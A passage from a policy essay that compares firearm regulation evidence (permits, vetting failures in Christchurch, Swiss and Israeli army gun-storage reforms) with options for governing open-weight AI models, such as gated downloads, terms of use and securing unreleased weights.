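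No court has settled the matter, and regulation faces obstacles beyond the First Amendment. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open models. Mark and Scher think Congress would have to pass a new law, because existing agencies lack the authority.

Vagle proposes building free-speech protections into any system of official approval. Legislators could then act before courts decide whether weights are speech, and their law could survive even if judges later decide that they are.

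American law has a precedent for such protections. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court considered a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Court required a censor to decide quickly, to go to court promptly if it wanted to keep a film off the screen, and to prove that the law allowed the ban. A similar rule for AI might give an agency a month or two to test a model, then require it to persuade a judge that the law allows it to block the release. Clear published criteria would also help, as they do with a shall-issue gun permit.

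The deadline is the hard part, because if an AI agency runs out of time, the developer can publish weights that nobody can take back. A film board that misses its deadline only lets a cinema show a film that perhaps it shouldn't have. Legislators could let the AI agency ask a judge for more time when early tests look dangerous, but the judge would have to make a technical decision quickly on incomplete evidence.

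### Regulating use and building defences

People who see weights as information mostly want governments to punish harmful uses and help potential victims defend themselves. Truth on the Market puts much of the responsibility on companies that provide access to models over the internet, because they can see suspicious accounts, payments and patterns of questions. It also argues that existing American trade law probably couldn't stop downloads. Adding a Chinese developer to the government's export blacklist restricts what Americans may send the developer, but doesn't stop them from downloading its free model. The main emergency powers law exempts informational materials, and courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok.

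Truth on the Market argues that cheap open models should do routine defensive security work, such as spotting fraudulent emails and checking computers for intruders, because a $200-a-month subscription can't protect billions of devices. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a competition to build AI systems that find and fix software flaws, and released the resulting systems as open source.

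The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warns that regulating the use of AI can be more onerous than regulating models, and cites the European Union's AI Act and similar state bills in the United States. Rules about models burden a few developers, while rules about use can burden every hospital, bank and employer that runs a model, including many that have no AI specialists.

Supporters also warn that restrictions will drive people to use AI where nobody is monitoring it. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites a survey in which 69 percent of organisations suspected or had evidence that their employees used prohibited public AI tools. This suggests that bans on convenient tools don't work well, but the employees were mostly trying to do their jobs, so the survey is weak evidence about criminals. Gomes doesn't favour leaving open models alone, and would add safeguards to the chips that run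 them.

Watching for misuse works best for hosted models, where a provider already has some control, and helps least with the open models in dispute. Better defences would help against misuse of both, though they take time to build, particularly in biology.

### A blueprint and a working tool

Someone who downloads a gun file still needs a printer, materials, skill and time to make the gun, and then ammunition to fire it. At each step, the police might notice or the would-be attacker might give up. The finished gun may also jam, as the Halle attacker's guns did.

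Anyone who downloads an open model has a working tool, though they may need to rent computers to run the largest ones. If the test in *VanDerStok* is how close a product is to doing harm, weights are closer to a finished gun than a file for printing a gun is, and arguably closer than the kits that the Supreme Court let the government regulate. The history of printed guns may therefore make open models look safer than they are.

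It may also make laws on files look weaker than they are. New Jersey couldn't erase existing copies of the gun files, but it got Defense Distributed to stop sharing them and later to check who was asking for them. FOSS Force reports that the Manhattan district attorney, Alvin Bragg, persuaded an online library of 3D designs to remove its gun files. Tom's Hardware's *State of California sues 3D printer filament company Polymaker* reports that the state has sued Polymaker, which makes printing plastic, for allegedly promoting ghost guns. Businesses that operate openly have staff, bank accounts and reputations to protect, so they often obey laws that an anonymous uploader would ignore.

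Model developers and the main sites that host weights are businesses of this kind. They may also be harder to replace than a site for gun designs, which are small enough to email. Kimi K3.1 Pro's roughly three terabytes would take nearly three days to download over a 100-megabit home connection, and few volunteers could afford to send that much data to thousands of strangers. A model with 27 billion weights would take a little over half an hour over the same connection. Pressure on hosts would therefore slow the spread of the largest models much more than the spread of models that fit on a desktop computer.

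## Does screening and training people prevent harm?

Pressure on hosts slows a file's spread for everyone, including people who mean no harm. A permit is more selective, since it lets most applicants have a gun and refuses the few who look dangerous. Switzerland, the Czech Republic and Finland all rely on permits and have few gun homicides. But they are also prosperous and well policed, so they might be nearly as safe with looser rules. Most careful studies of changes to permit rules are about American states.

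### What the reviews found

*What Do We Know About the Association Between Firearm Legislation* (2016) reviewed 130 studies from 10 countries, published between 1950 and 2014. In some countries, gun deaths fell after the government introduced several restrictions at once. Background checks and other limits on buying guns were associated with fewer killings of intimate partners.

The reviewers also listed serious weaknesses. Most of the studies compared whole populations, so they couldn't show whether the people the law stopped were the ones who would have killed someone. Results often changed when researchers chose a different statistical model. The review's lead author, Santaella-Tenorio, said it was "not proof that gun laws reduce violence" and that some countries had very few studies, according to *Do Gun Restrictions Help Reduce Gun Deaths?*, from Columbia University's Mailman School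 of Public Health.

RAND's review of American gun laws uses stricter criteria for including studies. It excludes those that show only that states with a certain law had fewer deaths at one point in time, since many other differences between states could explain the lower numbers. The first edition, *The Science of Gun Policy* (2018), graded the remaining evidence roughly as follows.

| Grade | What it requires |
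|---|---|
| Inconclusive | Equally good studies disagree, or a single study finds only an uncertain effect |
| Limited | At least one sound study finds a significant effect, though others may be uncertain |
| Moderate | Two or more studies find significant effects in the same direction, and no equally good study contradicts them |
| Supportive | At least three studies agree, using at least two independent sets of data, or a rigorous experiment shows the effect |

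The grades rate the evidence, not the size of the effect. Even "supportive" is a modest standard, and RAND's researchers say the evidence is very limited compared with the evidence that smoking causes cancer.

The fifth and last scheduled edition of RAND's review, published in January 2026, covers 18 kinds of policy and 207 studies, up from 67 studies in the first edition. RAND (2026) is now more confident that permit-to-purchase laws, which require a permit before buying a gun, may reduce homicides, but the evidence is still far from conclusive. Napoletano (2026), in *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals*, reports that RAND grades the evidence as limited for both homicides and mass shootings.

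RAND finds stronger evidence for some rules that depend on a recorded fact. Napoletano reports supportive evidence that higher minimum ages for buying a gun reduce gun suicides among young people. There is moderate evidence that disarming people who are under domestic-violence restraining orders reduces killings of partners. An official can check a birth date or a court order without judging anyone's character.

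Rosanna Smart, who oversees the review, told The Trace (2024) that weak evidence doesn't mean a law is ineffective. Americans already own hundreds of millions of guns, so a rule about new purchases can only change gun deaths slowly. *The Science of Gun Policy* calculates that cutting homicides by 1 percent would save more than 1,500 lives over a decade, but a change that small would be hard to detect with ordinary statistical methods.

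Combinations of laws might have effects that are easier to see than those of single laws. The Trace describes another RAND study, in which states with the most restrictive laws had a gun death rate 20 percent lower than states with the most permissive ones. In *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* (2024), the estimated changes after single policies were "often small and uncertain". However, RAND's *Challenges and Prospects for Estimating Joint Effects of Gun Policies* warns researchers against using broad indexes of strictness, because they obscure the different ways laws work. The 20 percent difference is therefore of little use to a legislator deciding whether to copy the permit, the waiting period or the storage rule.

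### Connecticut and Missouri

The background check that American gun dealers run on buyers normally takes minutes. If the FBI hasn't finished it after three business days, the dealer may go ahead with the sale. Under a permit-to-purchase law, the buyer must first apply to an authority such as the local police. This gives officials more time to look into the applicant and makes it harder to send a friend with a clean record to buy the gun.

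Connecticut introduced a handgun permit in 1995, and Missouri abolished its own in 2007. Researchers have studied both changes with synthetic controls, the method Bartos and colleagues used to study Australia's 1996 buyback. For Connecticut, they give each of the other states without a permit law a weight, so that the states' combined death rate follows Connecticut's as closely as possible in the years before 1995. The combined rate after 1995 is then an estimate of what Connecticut's rate would have been without the law. Researchers usually repeat the calculation for states that didn't change their laws, to see how often a gap of the same size appears by chance.

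*Association between Connecticut's permit-to-purchase handgun law and homicides* (Rudolph, Stuart and colleagues, 2015) estimates that gun homicides were 40 percent lower over the law's first ten years than they would have been without it. *Governing* puts the estimate at 296 fewer deaths. Homicides by other means didn't fall, which is what one would expect if the law caused the drop.

*Did a Connecticut Gun Law Work?* (VerBruggen, 2015) is a quick critique written without seeing the full paper. The artificial Connecticut was mostly Rhode Island, with some Maryland and traces of three other states. Rhode Island had an odd rise in murders just after Connecticut's law took effect, so Connecticut may have looked good mainly by comparison with a few bad years in Rhode Island. VerBruggen also found no obvious fall in Connecticut's overall murder rate compared with the national rate.

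Later work partly answers this criticism. *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy*, a 2022 review, notes that a simpler comparison with other states also found that gun homicides fell, though by less. It also describes a study by McCourt and colleagues, who followed Connecticut until 2017 and estimated a 28 percent reduction.

It is still hard to be sure that the permit requirement caused the fall, because synthetic controls can isolate its effect only if no other gun rules change during the period. The 1995 law also raised the minimum age for buying a handgun to 21. In 1999 Connecticut became the first state to let police seize guns from people they considered dangerous, a policy that other studies link to fewer gun deaths.

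Missouri provides a useful check because it repealed its handgun purchaser law rather than adopting one. McCourt and colleagues estimated that gun homicides rose by 47 percent after the repeal. More of the guns police recovered from crimes had also been bought in the state, which is consistent with guns having become easier to buy there. But Missouri later lowered the minimum age for carrying a concealed gun, which could also have affected gun deaths, and a different method didn't reproduce the estimated rise in gun suicides. *Evaluating Missouri's Handgun Purchaser Law* (2019) explains that if something like a recession affects Missouri more than the states it is compared with, the difference will look like an effect of the repeal in a simple before-and-after comparison.

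Later studies examined other kinds of harm and two more states. Oliphant, Crifasi and colleagues (2025), in *Association of firearm purchaser licensing laws with intimate partner homicide*, found more gun killings of intimate partners after Missouri's repeal, but no significant change when Connecticut and Maryland introduced permits or when Michigan partly repealed its permit requirement. *Firearm injury hospitalizations and handgun purchaser licensing laws* examined people hospitalized with gunshot wounds between 2000 and 2016.

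| Change in the law | Outcome | Estimated effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut introduces permit, 1995 | Gun homicides | 40% lower (first ten years) | Rudolph and colleagues |
| Connecticut introduces permit, 1995 | Gun homicides | 28% lower (to 2017) | *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy* |
| Connecticut introduces permit, 1995 | Gun suicides | 15% to 33% lower | *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy* |
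| Missouri abolishes permit, 2007 | Gun homicides | 47% higher | *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy* |
| Missouri abolishes permit, 2007 | Gun suicides | 16% to 24% higher | *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy* |
| Missouri abolishes permit, 2007 | Killings of partners with guns | 27.6% higher | Oliphant and colleagues |
| Missouri abolishes permit, 2007 | Hospital stays for gun injuries | 35.7% higher | *Firearm injury hospitalizations and handgun purchaser licensing laws* |
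| Maryland introduces permit, 2013 | Hospital stays for gun injuries | 32.3% lower | *Firearm injury hospitalizations and handgun purchaser licensing laws* |

The evidence in the table is weaker than it looks, because most of the rows describe the same two events. The researchers also overlap. One academic co-authored seven of the 17 studies of gun laws using synthetic controls that the 2022 review found.

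Background checks without a permit have a weaker record. The same review found no clear fall in gun deaths after California, Maryland and Pennsylvania extended checks to more sales, and no clear rise after Indiana and Tennessee repealed such laws. *Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates* (Siegel, 2024) compared 48 states and likewise found lower gun homicide rates with permits but not with checks alone. Siegel warns that the states that adopt permits may already be safer. According to Napoletano, however, RAND finds moderate evidence that extending checks to private sales reduces homicides.

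Many sellers may ignore laws that extend background checks. After Delaware, Colorado and Washington passed such laws, the number of checks rose only in Delaware. Many law enforcement officials in Colorado said they wouldn't enforce the law, and opponents in Washington held a rally called "I will not comply". *A synthetic control study of the effects of comprehensive background check policies* (Charbonneau, McCort and colleagues, 2026) notes that studies of individuals often find benefits from checks that don't show up in the population as a whole. Poor compliance would help explain this difference.

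Permits probably reduce gun deaths in the United States, but it's unclear by how much, or how much of the effect comes from screening. Applying for a permit takes time, and RAND finds moderate evidence that waiting periods alone reduce gun suicides and homicides. Permits may therefore save some lives by delaying purchases, even when the applicant is approved.

### What a safety course adds

The evidence for training is thinner than the evidence for permits. The first edition of *The Science of Gun Policy* didn't list training requirements as a separate class of policy. In 1998, Massachusetts made 23 changes to its gun laws, including a training requirement. Gun suicides fell afterwards, but no study could separate the effect of training from the effects of the other 22 changes.

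*Deregulation of public civilian gun carrying and violent crimes* comes closer to testing training separately. It studied states that stopped requiring a permit to carry a concealed gun between 1981 and 2019. Gun assaults rose in the states that had required applicants to complete live firearm training. The training may have helped, but these states abolished the whole permit, not just the training requirement, and permits that required training may also have been stricter in other ways.

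A course can plausibly prevent accidents, for instance by teaching people to unload a gun before cleaning it. It may also discourage someone who wants a gun quickly, and it gives an instructor a chance to notice a worrying student. But the lessons themselves won't change the mind of someone who has already decided to kill, and they may make that person a better shot.

### How the Christchurch attacker got his licence

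The man who killed 51 people in Christchurch passed New Zealand's firearms safety test. A Royal Commission of Inquiry reported in 2020 on how he had obtained his licence. He was an Australian who moved to New Zealand in August 2017, applied for a licence within weeks and received it that November. He had no serious criminal record. Police inspected his home and interviewed him, as the rules required.

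The police also had to interview two referees, one of them a partner or close relative who could speak about his character. He named his sister, but she lived in Australia, and the police asked for someone in New Zealand. He then offered a friend he knew mainly through online games. The friend's parent was the other referee. The Commission found that the police hadn't properly examined whether the friend knew him well enough to stand in for a relative. It criticised both the handling of his application and the guidance and training that police gave their vetting staff.

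The procedure looked complete because the police had interviewed two referees, as the form required, but they had not heard from the one witness who had lived with the applicant. Better vetting might have exposed his views, or he might have found another referee who knew nothing about them.

Once he had the licence, nobody had to review him again for ten years. He could buy ordinary rifles without registering them, and he bought large magazines that made them far more dangerous. In July 2018 he went to hospital after accidentally firing a gun at home. The law did not require staff to tell the police, who did not learn of it. If the law had required a review of owners after such incidents, the police would at least have had another chance to question him.

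This failure shows that vetting works poorly against a patient person with a clean record. Such people are rare among gun owners and probably account for few ordinary homicides, but one of them can kill many people in a single attack. The failure doesn't show that vetting is useless, because the people whom vetting stops rarely make the news.

### Clubs, neighbours and the army

The Christchurch attacker practised at two rifle clubs, but contact with other shooters didn't stop him. In 2020, a member of a German shooting club killed nine people in Hanau and then his mother. Three months earlier, he had sent prosecutors a long, delusional complaint, but he kept his guns.

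Clubs may still prevent harm without anyone knowing it. A club can refuse a volatile newcomer, and regular members may notice when someone becomes depressed or starts talking about revenge. The Swiss and Finnish rules that require proof of regular shooting give other members time to get to know someone, but a club secretary who confirms a member's attendance is not certifying that the member is safe.

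The Swiss army has more power than a shooting club, since it screens its recruits and can take their rifles away. Yet in November 2007 a soldier who had just finished basic training used his army rifle to shoot dead a 16-year-old stranger at a Zurich bus stop. The army tightened its checks afterwards.

It is very hard to measure how much good these measures do in Switzerland. The Weapons Act took effect nationwide in 1999, so no cantons remained under the old rules for comparison. The UNODC rate for 2023 implies only about a dozen gun homicides. If better screening prevented a quarter of them, it would save three lives a year, far fewer than the rise of about ten deaths between 2014 and 2015. No statistical method can reliably detect an effect of that size in a few years of data.

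Comparing club members with other gun owners wouldn't show whether screening and training prevent harm, because people who enjoy spending time at a club may already be more settled than people who keep a pistol and avoid company. Soldiers differ from civilians too, because the army has already turned some people away. The most informative Swiss study of access to guns examined an army reform that left fewer soldiers with guns at home, so it provides evidence about the supply of guns rather than the quality of vetting.

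The Swiss record is therefore compatible with two explanations. Clubs, military service and permits may together keep dangerous people away from guns, or Switzerland's wealth, competent police and low crime may matter most, with the gun rules making a small difference. The American evidence makes it more likely that permits have some effect, but it doesn't show that they explain the whole gap between Switzerland and the United States.

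### Checking the users of hosted models

A provider that hosts its own model can copy much of a permit system. OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Its models limit help with some hacking tasks because an attacker's request can be hard to distinguish from that of a security engineer, who may need the same program to prove that a flaw is real. Individuals can verify their identity to get fewer refusals, and companies can apply for a whole team. Approved users are still not allowed to steal data, spread malware or attack systems without permission.

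In some ways this gives a provider more control than any police force has over gun owners. The provider can close an account in seconds, while police have to go to a house and find the gun. The provider can also monitor how people use the model. Swiss cantonal authorities don't know what owners do with their pistols from day to day, and few owners would accept a permit that let them monitor this. A hospital or law firm may have similar doubts about letting an AI company read its most sensitive questions.

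An identity check deters people who are afraid of being traced and lets the provider block someone it has already expelled, but it can't reveal a newcomer's intentions. The Christchurch attacker could have passed one with his passport. A scheme for biology could ask for more, such as a university post and approval from the laboratory's safety committee. Colleagues could then vouch for an applicant, but the scheme would exclude capable people outside established institutions.

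Misuse can also come through an approved user's account. Someone may lend or sell their account, as people with clean records sometimes buy guns for those who can't. A password is also far easier to steal than a rifle in a locked cabinet. Providers can reduce this risk by looking for sudden changes in how an account is used, which is one advantage of monitoring people after approving them.

An AI company's decision to approve or refuse a user is usually closer to may-issue than shall-issue. A Swiss applicant who is refused a permit can appeal to a court, but a user refused by an AI company may only be able to ask the company to reconsider. A small security firm that can't get access could lose business to a large one that can. Published criteria and an outside appeal would make these schemes fairer, especially if access to the best models becomes necessary for the job.

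Connecticut's gun permit requirement seems to have helped even though people could still get guns illegally or in other states. Screening can help even if some people get around it, as long as doing so takes effort. But getting around it becomes easier as open models improve. At the current gap between closed and open models, a provider that screens access to a particular hacking ability may give defenders only a few months before anyone can download something similar.

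### Gated downloads

A developer can ask people the same questions before letting them download a model's weights. Hugging Face lets developers require contact details or approve each request manually. But an approved person can pass the weights on, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA model.

The risk of a leak depends heavily on the number of recipients. Suppose each approved researcher has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the weights, whether through carelessness, theft or choice. If these chances are independent, a release to 50 researchers has about a 5 percent chance of at least one leak, and a release to 1,000 has about a 63 percent chance. A gun authority that approved 1,000 people with the same error rate would expect to put one gun in the wrong hands, whereas an AI developer would lose control of the model altogether after a single leak.

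Gated access is therefore a reasonable way to share a risky model with a few well-protected laboratories, but a bad way to release one to the public, however carefully the developer reads the applications. The developer could put a hidden mark in each copy to identify whoever leaked it, which might make recipients more careful but wouldn't recover the leaked copies.

### What terms of use can do

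Most open developers don't check users and rely on legal terms. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Of these, 61.4 percent came with permissive terms such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, which were written for ordinary software and let people use, change and pass on the material freely. Only 21.2 percent had a policy against harmful uses, and another 15 percent stated no terms.

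Even Alibaba's Qwen family, 19.2 percent of the sample, mostly used Apache terms. Alibaba has published a separate usage policy for Qwen, but the model pages and legal terms don't mention it, so Chae and colleagues didn't count it as a policy.

They give several reasons why such policies are hard to enforce. American courts are reluctant to enforce terms that appear only behind a link and that users never clearly accepted. If a developer offers a model under an Apache license and also forbids certain uses, the license's broad permission may override the ban. The license also rests on copyright, which may not cover weights because the law generally protects works by human authors. Finally, a developer usually can't see what people do with their copies, so it won't know whom to sue.

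Some developers avoid part of this problem by writing restrictions into the main legal terms, as Meta does for Llama. Chae and colleagues want this approach to spread, with standard lists of banned uses and clearer safety information. Such terms could work well with companies. A bank building on an open model will have lawyers read the terms, and the developer can find the bank if it breaks them.

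Criminals who plan to extort money from hospitals have already accepted the risk of prison and won't worry much about breaching a model's terms of use. A firearm licence matters to them because a dealer may refuse to hand over a gun without it, whereas terms of use let anyone take the model first and leave the developer to find out later who broke them.

### Training AI users and relying on their peers

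A course for AI users could be quite useful for preventing accidents. Özcan and colleagues point out that people who adapt a model can weaken its safeguards without noticing. Someone who lets a model control a computer may give it access to files or systems it doesn't need. An employer could require staff to learn about these risks, as a shooting range requires newcomers to learn where to point a gun.

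A compulsory course for everyone who downloads weights would be much less sensible. The developer couldn't enforce it on people who got a copy elsewhere, and anyone who wanted to attack a network could take the course and do so anyway. Lessons on how attackers misuse models might even help that person. Users can also learn from a capable model much of what they would otherwise need training to do.

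Developer communities have some influence over their members. They can report a dangerous model to the site that hosts it, refuse to work with its maker or discourage others from using it. But nobody needs a community's approval to run a model at home, and members often know one another only by made-up names. Some groups openly compete to remove safeguards from new models and consider this useful.

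Downloaders don't seem to put much pressure on developers to document risks, either. Chae and colleagues looked for safety-related terms in the descriptions that accompany models, and found practically no relation between a model's popularity and the number of these terms in its description. The number depended mainly on which company had made the model. Meta and Google tended to write more about safety, and Qwen's makers less.

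Open-source developers often trust people they have never met, and that trust can be abused. For more than two years, someone using the name Jia Tan made helpful contributions to XZ Utils, a small compression program used in many Linux systems, and gradually gained control over its releases. In early 2024, Jia Tan hid a back door in the program that could have let an attacker into a huge number of servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it after noticing that logins took about half a second longer than they should.

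Jia Tan passed the community's informal vetting by behaving well for long enough, much as the Christchurch attacker passed formal vetting. But Freund could find the back door because the altered program was public and running on his own machine. Peers can catch a bad contribution to shared software because they use the same code, but they have no similar chance to notice someone misusing a downloaded open model in private.

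## Can storage and return rules work for something that copies?

Storage rules can work even on an owner nobody suspects, whom vetting would miss, because they keep every owner at some distance from the gun. The best evidence that this saves lives comes from Switzerland, where the army removed guns from many homes for reasons unrelated to preventing suicide.

### The Swiss army reform of 2003

Between March 2003 and February 2004, the Army XXI reform cut the Swiss army from about 400,000 soldiers to 200,000, mainly by discharging men at 33 instead of 43. The army also recruited a smaller share of young men, charged departing soldiers more to keep their guns, and began requiring a permit to do so. Most soldiers had no other gun, so the reform reduced access to guns for many men aged 18 to 43 and had much less effect on everyone else.

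Reisch, Steffen and colleagues (2013), in *Change in Suicide Rates in Switzerland Before and After Firearm Restriction*, examined whether fewer of these men then died by suicide. They used an interrupted time series, which meant fitting a trend to the monthly suicide rates from the eight years before the reform and extending it to the end of 2008. This gave a forecast of each month's rate if the old trend had continued. The rates had already been falling, so a before-and-after comparison would have attributed part of an older decline to the reform. They made the same forecasts for women of the same age and for men aged 44 to 53.

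| Group | Gun suicides | Suicides by other means | All suicides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men aged 18–43 | 2.64 fewer | 0.48 more | 2.16 fewer |
| Women aged 18–43 | 0.03 fewer | 0.29 more | 0.26 more |
| Men aged 44–53 | 1.43 fewer | 4.06 more | 2.63 more |

The table shows how far each group's yearly suicide rates per 100,000 people differed from the forecast after the reform. For the younger men, the falls in gun suicides and in all suicides were statistically significant, but the small rise in suicides by other methods was not. The reduction in all suicides was about 8 percent of their pre-reform rate of 25.7.

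This means about 37 fewer gun suicides a year and 7 more suicides by other means, a net reduction of 30 deaths. Reisch and colleagues put substitution at 22 percent, which is the 7 additional deaths divided by the 30 lives saved. Divided by the 37 gun suicides avoided, it is about 18 percent. By either measure, most of the men who would have used a gun evidently didn't turn to another method.

The researchers also repeated part of the analysis with 33 false reform dates, going back as far as 15 years. None fitted the data as well as the real date, so the researchers are less likely to have mistaken a random dip for an effect of the reform.

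The older men are an imperfect comparison group. Their gun suicides also fell, by a nearly statistically significant amount, possibly because some had lived with a relative's army gun. Their suicides by other means rose significantly, for reasons that are unclear from the study. Something besides the reform was clearly affecting Swiss suicide rates in those years, and it may have affected younger men too.

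Reisch and colleagues list other weaknesses in their study. They had no count of guns in homes, only of soldiers. Leaving the army early may have relieved some men of stress. The government also began withdrawing soldiers' ammunition in late 2007, which could have affected the last months of data. The researchers conclude that the figures fit a preventive effect but can't prove one.

*Suicide by firearm in Switzerland* (Thoeni, Reisch and colleagues, 2018) examined the files of Swiss forensic institutes for 2000 to 2010. Of the 1,112 gun suicides in which the type of weapon could be identified, 39 percent involved a current or former army weapon. Gun suicides fell over the period, and the whole fall was among men aged 18 to 43 using army weapons. Suicides with other guns among men of the same age did not change significantly. A stronger economy or better mental health care should have reduced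 suicides with both kinds of gun.

The files cover only 43 percent of Swiss gun suicides in those years, and Thoeni and colleagues can't rule out chance or a change in soldiers' attitudes to the army gun. They also found that people who used army weapons were less likely to have attempted suicide before. The army would therefore have had less evidence of risk when screening these men, so removing the gun could prevent some suicides that screening would have missed.

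Reisch worked on both studies, so a separate analysis of the reform is useful. In *Gun prevalence and suicide*, Balestra (2018) estimated that a 10 percent fall in the number of guns reduces gun suicides by about 4.8 percent, with a smaller effect where guns are already scarce. Balestra also concluded that other methods are not perfect replacements for guns.

### Rifles at the base and guns at home

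The Israeli army changed access to guns more directly. Its conscripts, mostly aged 18 to 21, used to take their rifles home at weekends, but from 2006 they had to leave them at the base. In the three years before the change, guns accounted for about 90 percent of suicides in the army, according to Harvard School of Public Health's *Other Lethal Means Reduction Studies Bibliography*. Lubin, Werbeloff and colleagues found in *Decrease in suicide rates after a change of policy* that suicides then fell by 40 percent, from an average of 28 a year to 16.5. Gun suicides at weekends fell from ten a year to three, while the weekday rate did not change significantly.

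The difference between weekends and weekdays matters because the army was also training commanders to recognise distress and placing mental health officers in units, as Shelef, Laur and colleagues (2015) describe in *A military suicide prevention program in the Israeli Defense Force*. Those measures probably helped, but they don't easily explain a fall in suicides concentrated at weekends.

Since 2010, Swiss soldiers have been able to store their army guns at an arsenal free of charge between periods of service. By the end of June 2016, only 789 of 170,000 army guns were there, according to Swissinfo's *Soldiers prefer to keep guns at home than in barracks*. The canton of Geneva, which had campaigned for deposits, accounted for 160 of them, and Uri for one. An intercantonal group had estimated that about 25,000 guns could be stored this way. Soldiers have little reason to make the trip when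 they feel well and may not think of it in a crisis. They can also keep their guns when they leave the army. When the army cut its numbers, it stopped paying to disable burst fire on departing soldiers' rifles, so they had to pay up to 100 francs themselves, according to Swissinfo.

Results from other countries are less clear. In 2003 Norway's armed forces disabled the weapons that members of the Home Guard, a part-time force, kept at home. Gjertsen, Leenaars and Vollrath (2013), in *Mixed Impact of Firearms Restrictions on Fatal Firearm Injuries in Males*, found that gun homicides of men then fell, but detected no effect on suicide. There were only about seven such homicides a year, and the researchers had no data on whether Home Guard weapons were involved. Many Norwegians also own hunting guns, so disabling one weapon may have left another in the same house.

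In New Zealand, gun suicides fell by 46 percent after a stricter gun law in the 1990s, but *Firearms legislation and reductions in firearm-related suicide deaths in New Zealand* found no associated fall in the overall suicide rate. People may have switched to other methods, though the overall rate could also have risen for unrelated reasons. Data from American states suggest that such switching is usually far from complete. RAND finds that household gun ownership is associated with 60 percent of the variation in suicide rates between states, more than any other factor it examined.

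American child-access laws, which typically punish an adult who leaves a gun where a child can get it, give more evidence about storage. RAND's *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023) gives its highest grade, "supportive", to the evidence that these laws reduce gun homicides and self-injuries among young people. Only two other kinds of law had evidence that strong at the time, and both appeared to increase violence. Unlike purchase permits, which affect only new sales, child-access laws apply to guns that people already own.

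Child access prevention laws have a modest effect on suicide. *Association between youth-focused firearm laws and youth suicides* estimates that suicides among 14- to 17-year-olds were 8.3 percent lower with these laws. Oliphant, Degli Esposti and colleagues (2026) say in *Child access prevention laws and firearm storage in the US* that it is unclear whether the laws change how owners store guns, so it is not obvious how they work.

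### Impulsive and planned misuse

Storage rules save lives mainly because many people attempt suicide within minutes of deciding to, and the crisis often passes. Someone who can't reach a gun for an hour may therefore never die by suicide. Most people who survive an attempt don't later die by suicide. Among nearly 49,000 Swedes who went to hospital after an attempt, about 88 percent had not died by suicide two or three decades later.

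Such a delay is much less of an obstacle to someone who plans an attack in advance. The Christchurch attacker prepared for more than a year, and unlocking a cabinet would have taken him a minute.

The AI misuse that worries governments most is planned in advance. Even a skilled human needs many hours to carry out a network attack like the one AISI simulates. A ransomware gang may prepare for weeks, and someone trying to make a biological weapon would probably need much longer. Waiting an afternoon to get a model would hardly change their plans.

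Other misuse of AI can be impulsive. A teenager might make a fake nude picture of a classmate after a quarrel, or a rejected partner might have a chatbot write dozens of threats. A person in a suicidal crisis might also turn to a chatbot. A hosted provider can refuse the first two requests and direct the third person to a crisis line. Someone running an open model at home gets only the safeguards still in that copy.

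Beginners face some delay with open models because they have to choose a model, install software and wait for the download. Many people would give up or calm down in that time. But someone who already has a model installed faces no delay, and a ready-made app removes most of it for beginners, so taking "nudify" apps out of app stores may prevent more of this abuse than trying to lock up the image models they run on.

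More capable models may also let people commit crimes on impulse that now take long preparation. Someone who has just lost a job is unlikely to stay angry through months of learning to break into the former employer's network. If a model could do most of the work, the same person might manage it in an evening. Delaying access would then be more valuable than it is today, but a developer couldn't impose a delay on people who already had the weights.

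### Guarding weights before release

Before release, weights are much more like a rifle in an armoury. The developer decides where to keep them and who can access them, and securing them stops other people from getting them. Lawmakers in Europe and California have already created something close to a storage duty.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect them adequately against cyberattack. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how to comply. Developers that sign it must plan for threats from outside attackers and from their own staff, and must protect the weights until they publish or securely delete them. The code exempts a model that is less capable than one already available for download. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they secure "unreleased model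 weights". Neither the code nor SB 53 requires anyone to secure weights that are already public.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, describes what good storage would involve. It lists 38 ways to steal weights, including bribing employees and exploiting software flaws, and defines five security levels. The lowest would stop amateurs, and the highest is meant to withstand the most capable states. Nevo and colleagues recommend keeping all copies on a few closely monitored systems and giving fewer people access. They say protecting weights from the strongest attackers would take much more investment over several years.

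Some of these measures are already in use. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must approve certain kinds of access. It also limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights. With such a limit, larger models take longer to steal. Suppose an alarm went off whenever more than 10 megabits a second left the system. A thief who stayed under that limit would need about four weeks to copy a three-terabyte model, which would give security staff time to notice. Anthropic said the controls were meant to stop criminals and similar attackers but might not stop the most sophisticated ones.

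The armoury comparison still makes the benefit of guarding weights seem longer-lasting than it is. An army can keep a rifle locked up for decades, and the lock remains useful even if rival armies have rifles too. Guarding weights prevents the spread of a dangerous ability only until another developer publishes a model that has it. Even a few months, though, could be enough for software companies to fix the flaws a new model finds.

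Once a model is openly released, requiring downloaders to store it securely would achieve almost nothing. Locking up a gun can keep it from a burglar who would find it hard to get one otherwise, but a hacker has no need to steal a hospital's copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro when the model is free to download.

Storage rules still make sense for people who modify an open model and don't release the result. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss to carry out malicious tasks, it created a dangerous version that the public doesn't have. A security company that trains an open model to attack its clients' networks also creates one. These versions should be protected like an unreleased model, even though anyone can download the original.

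### Reporting losses

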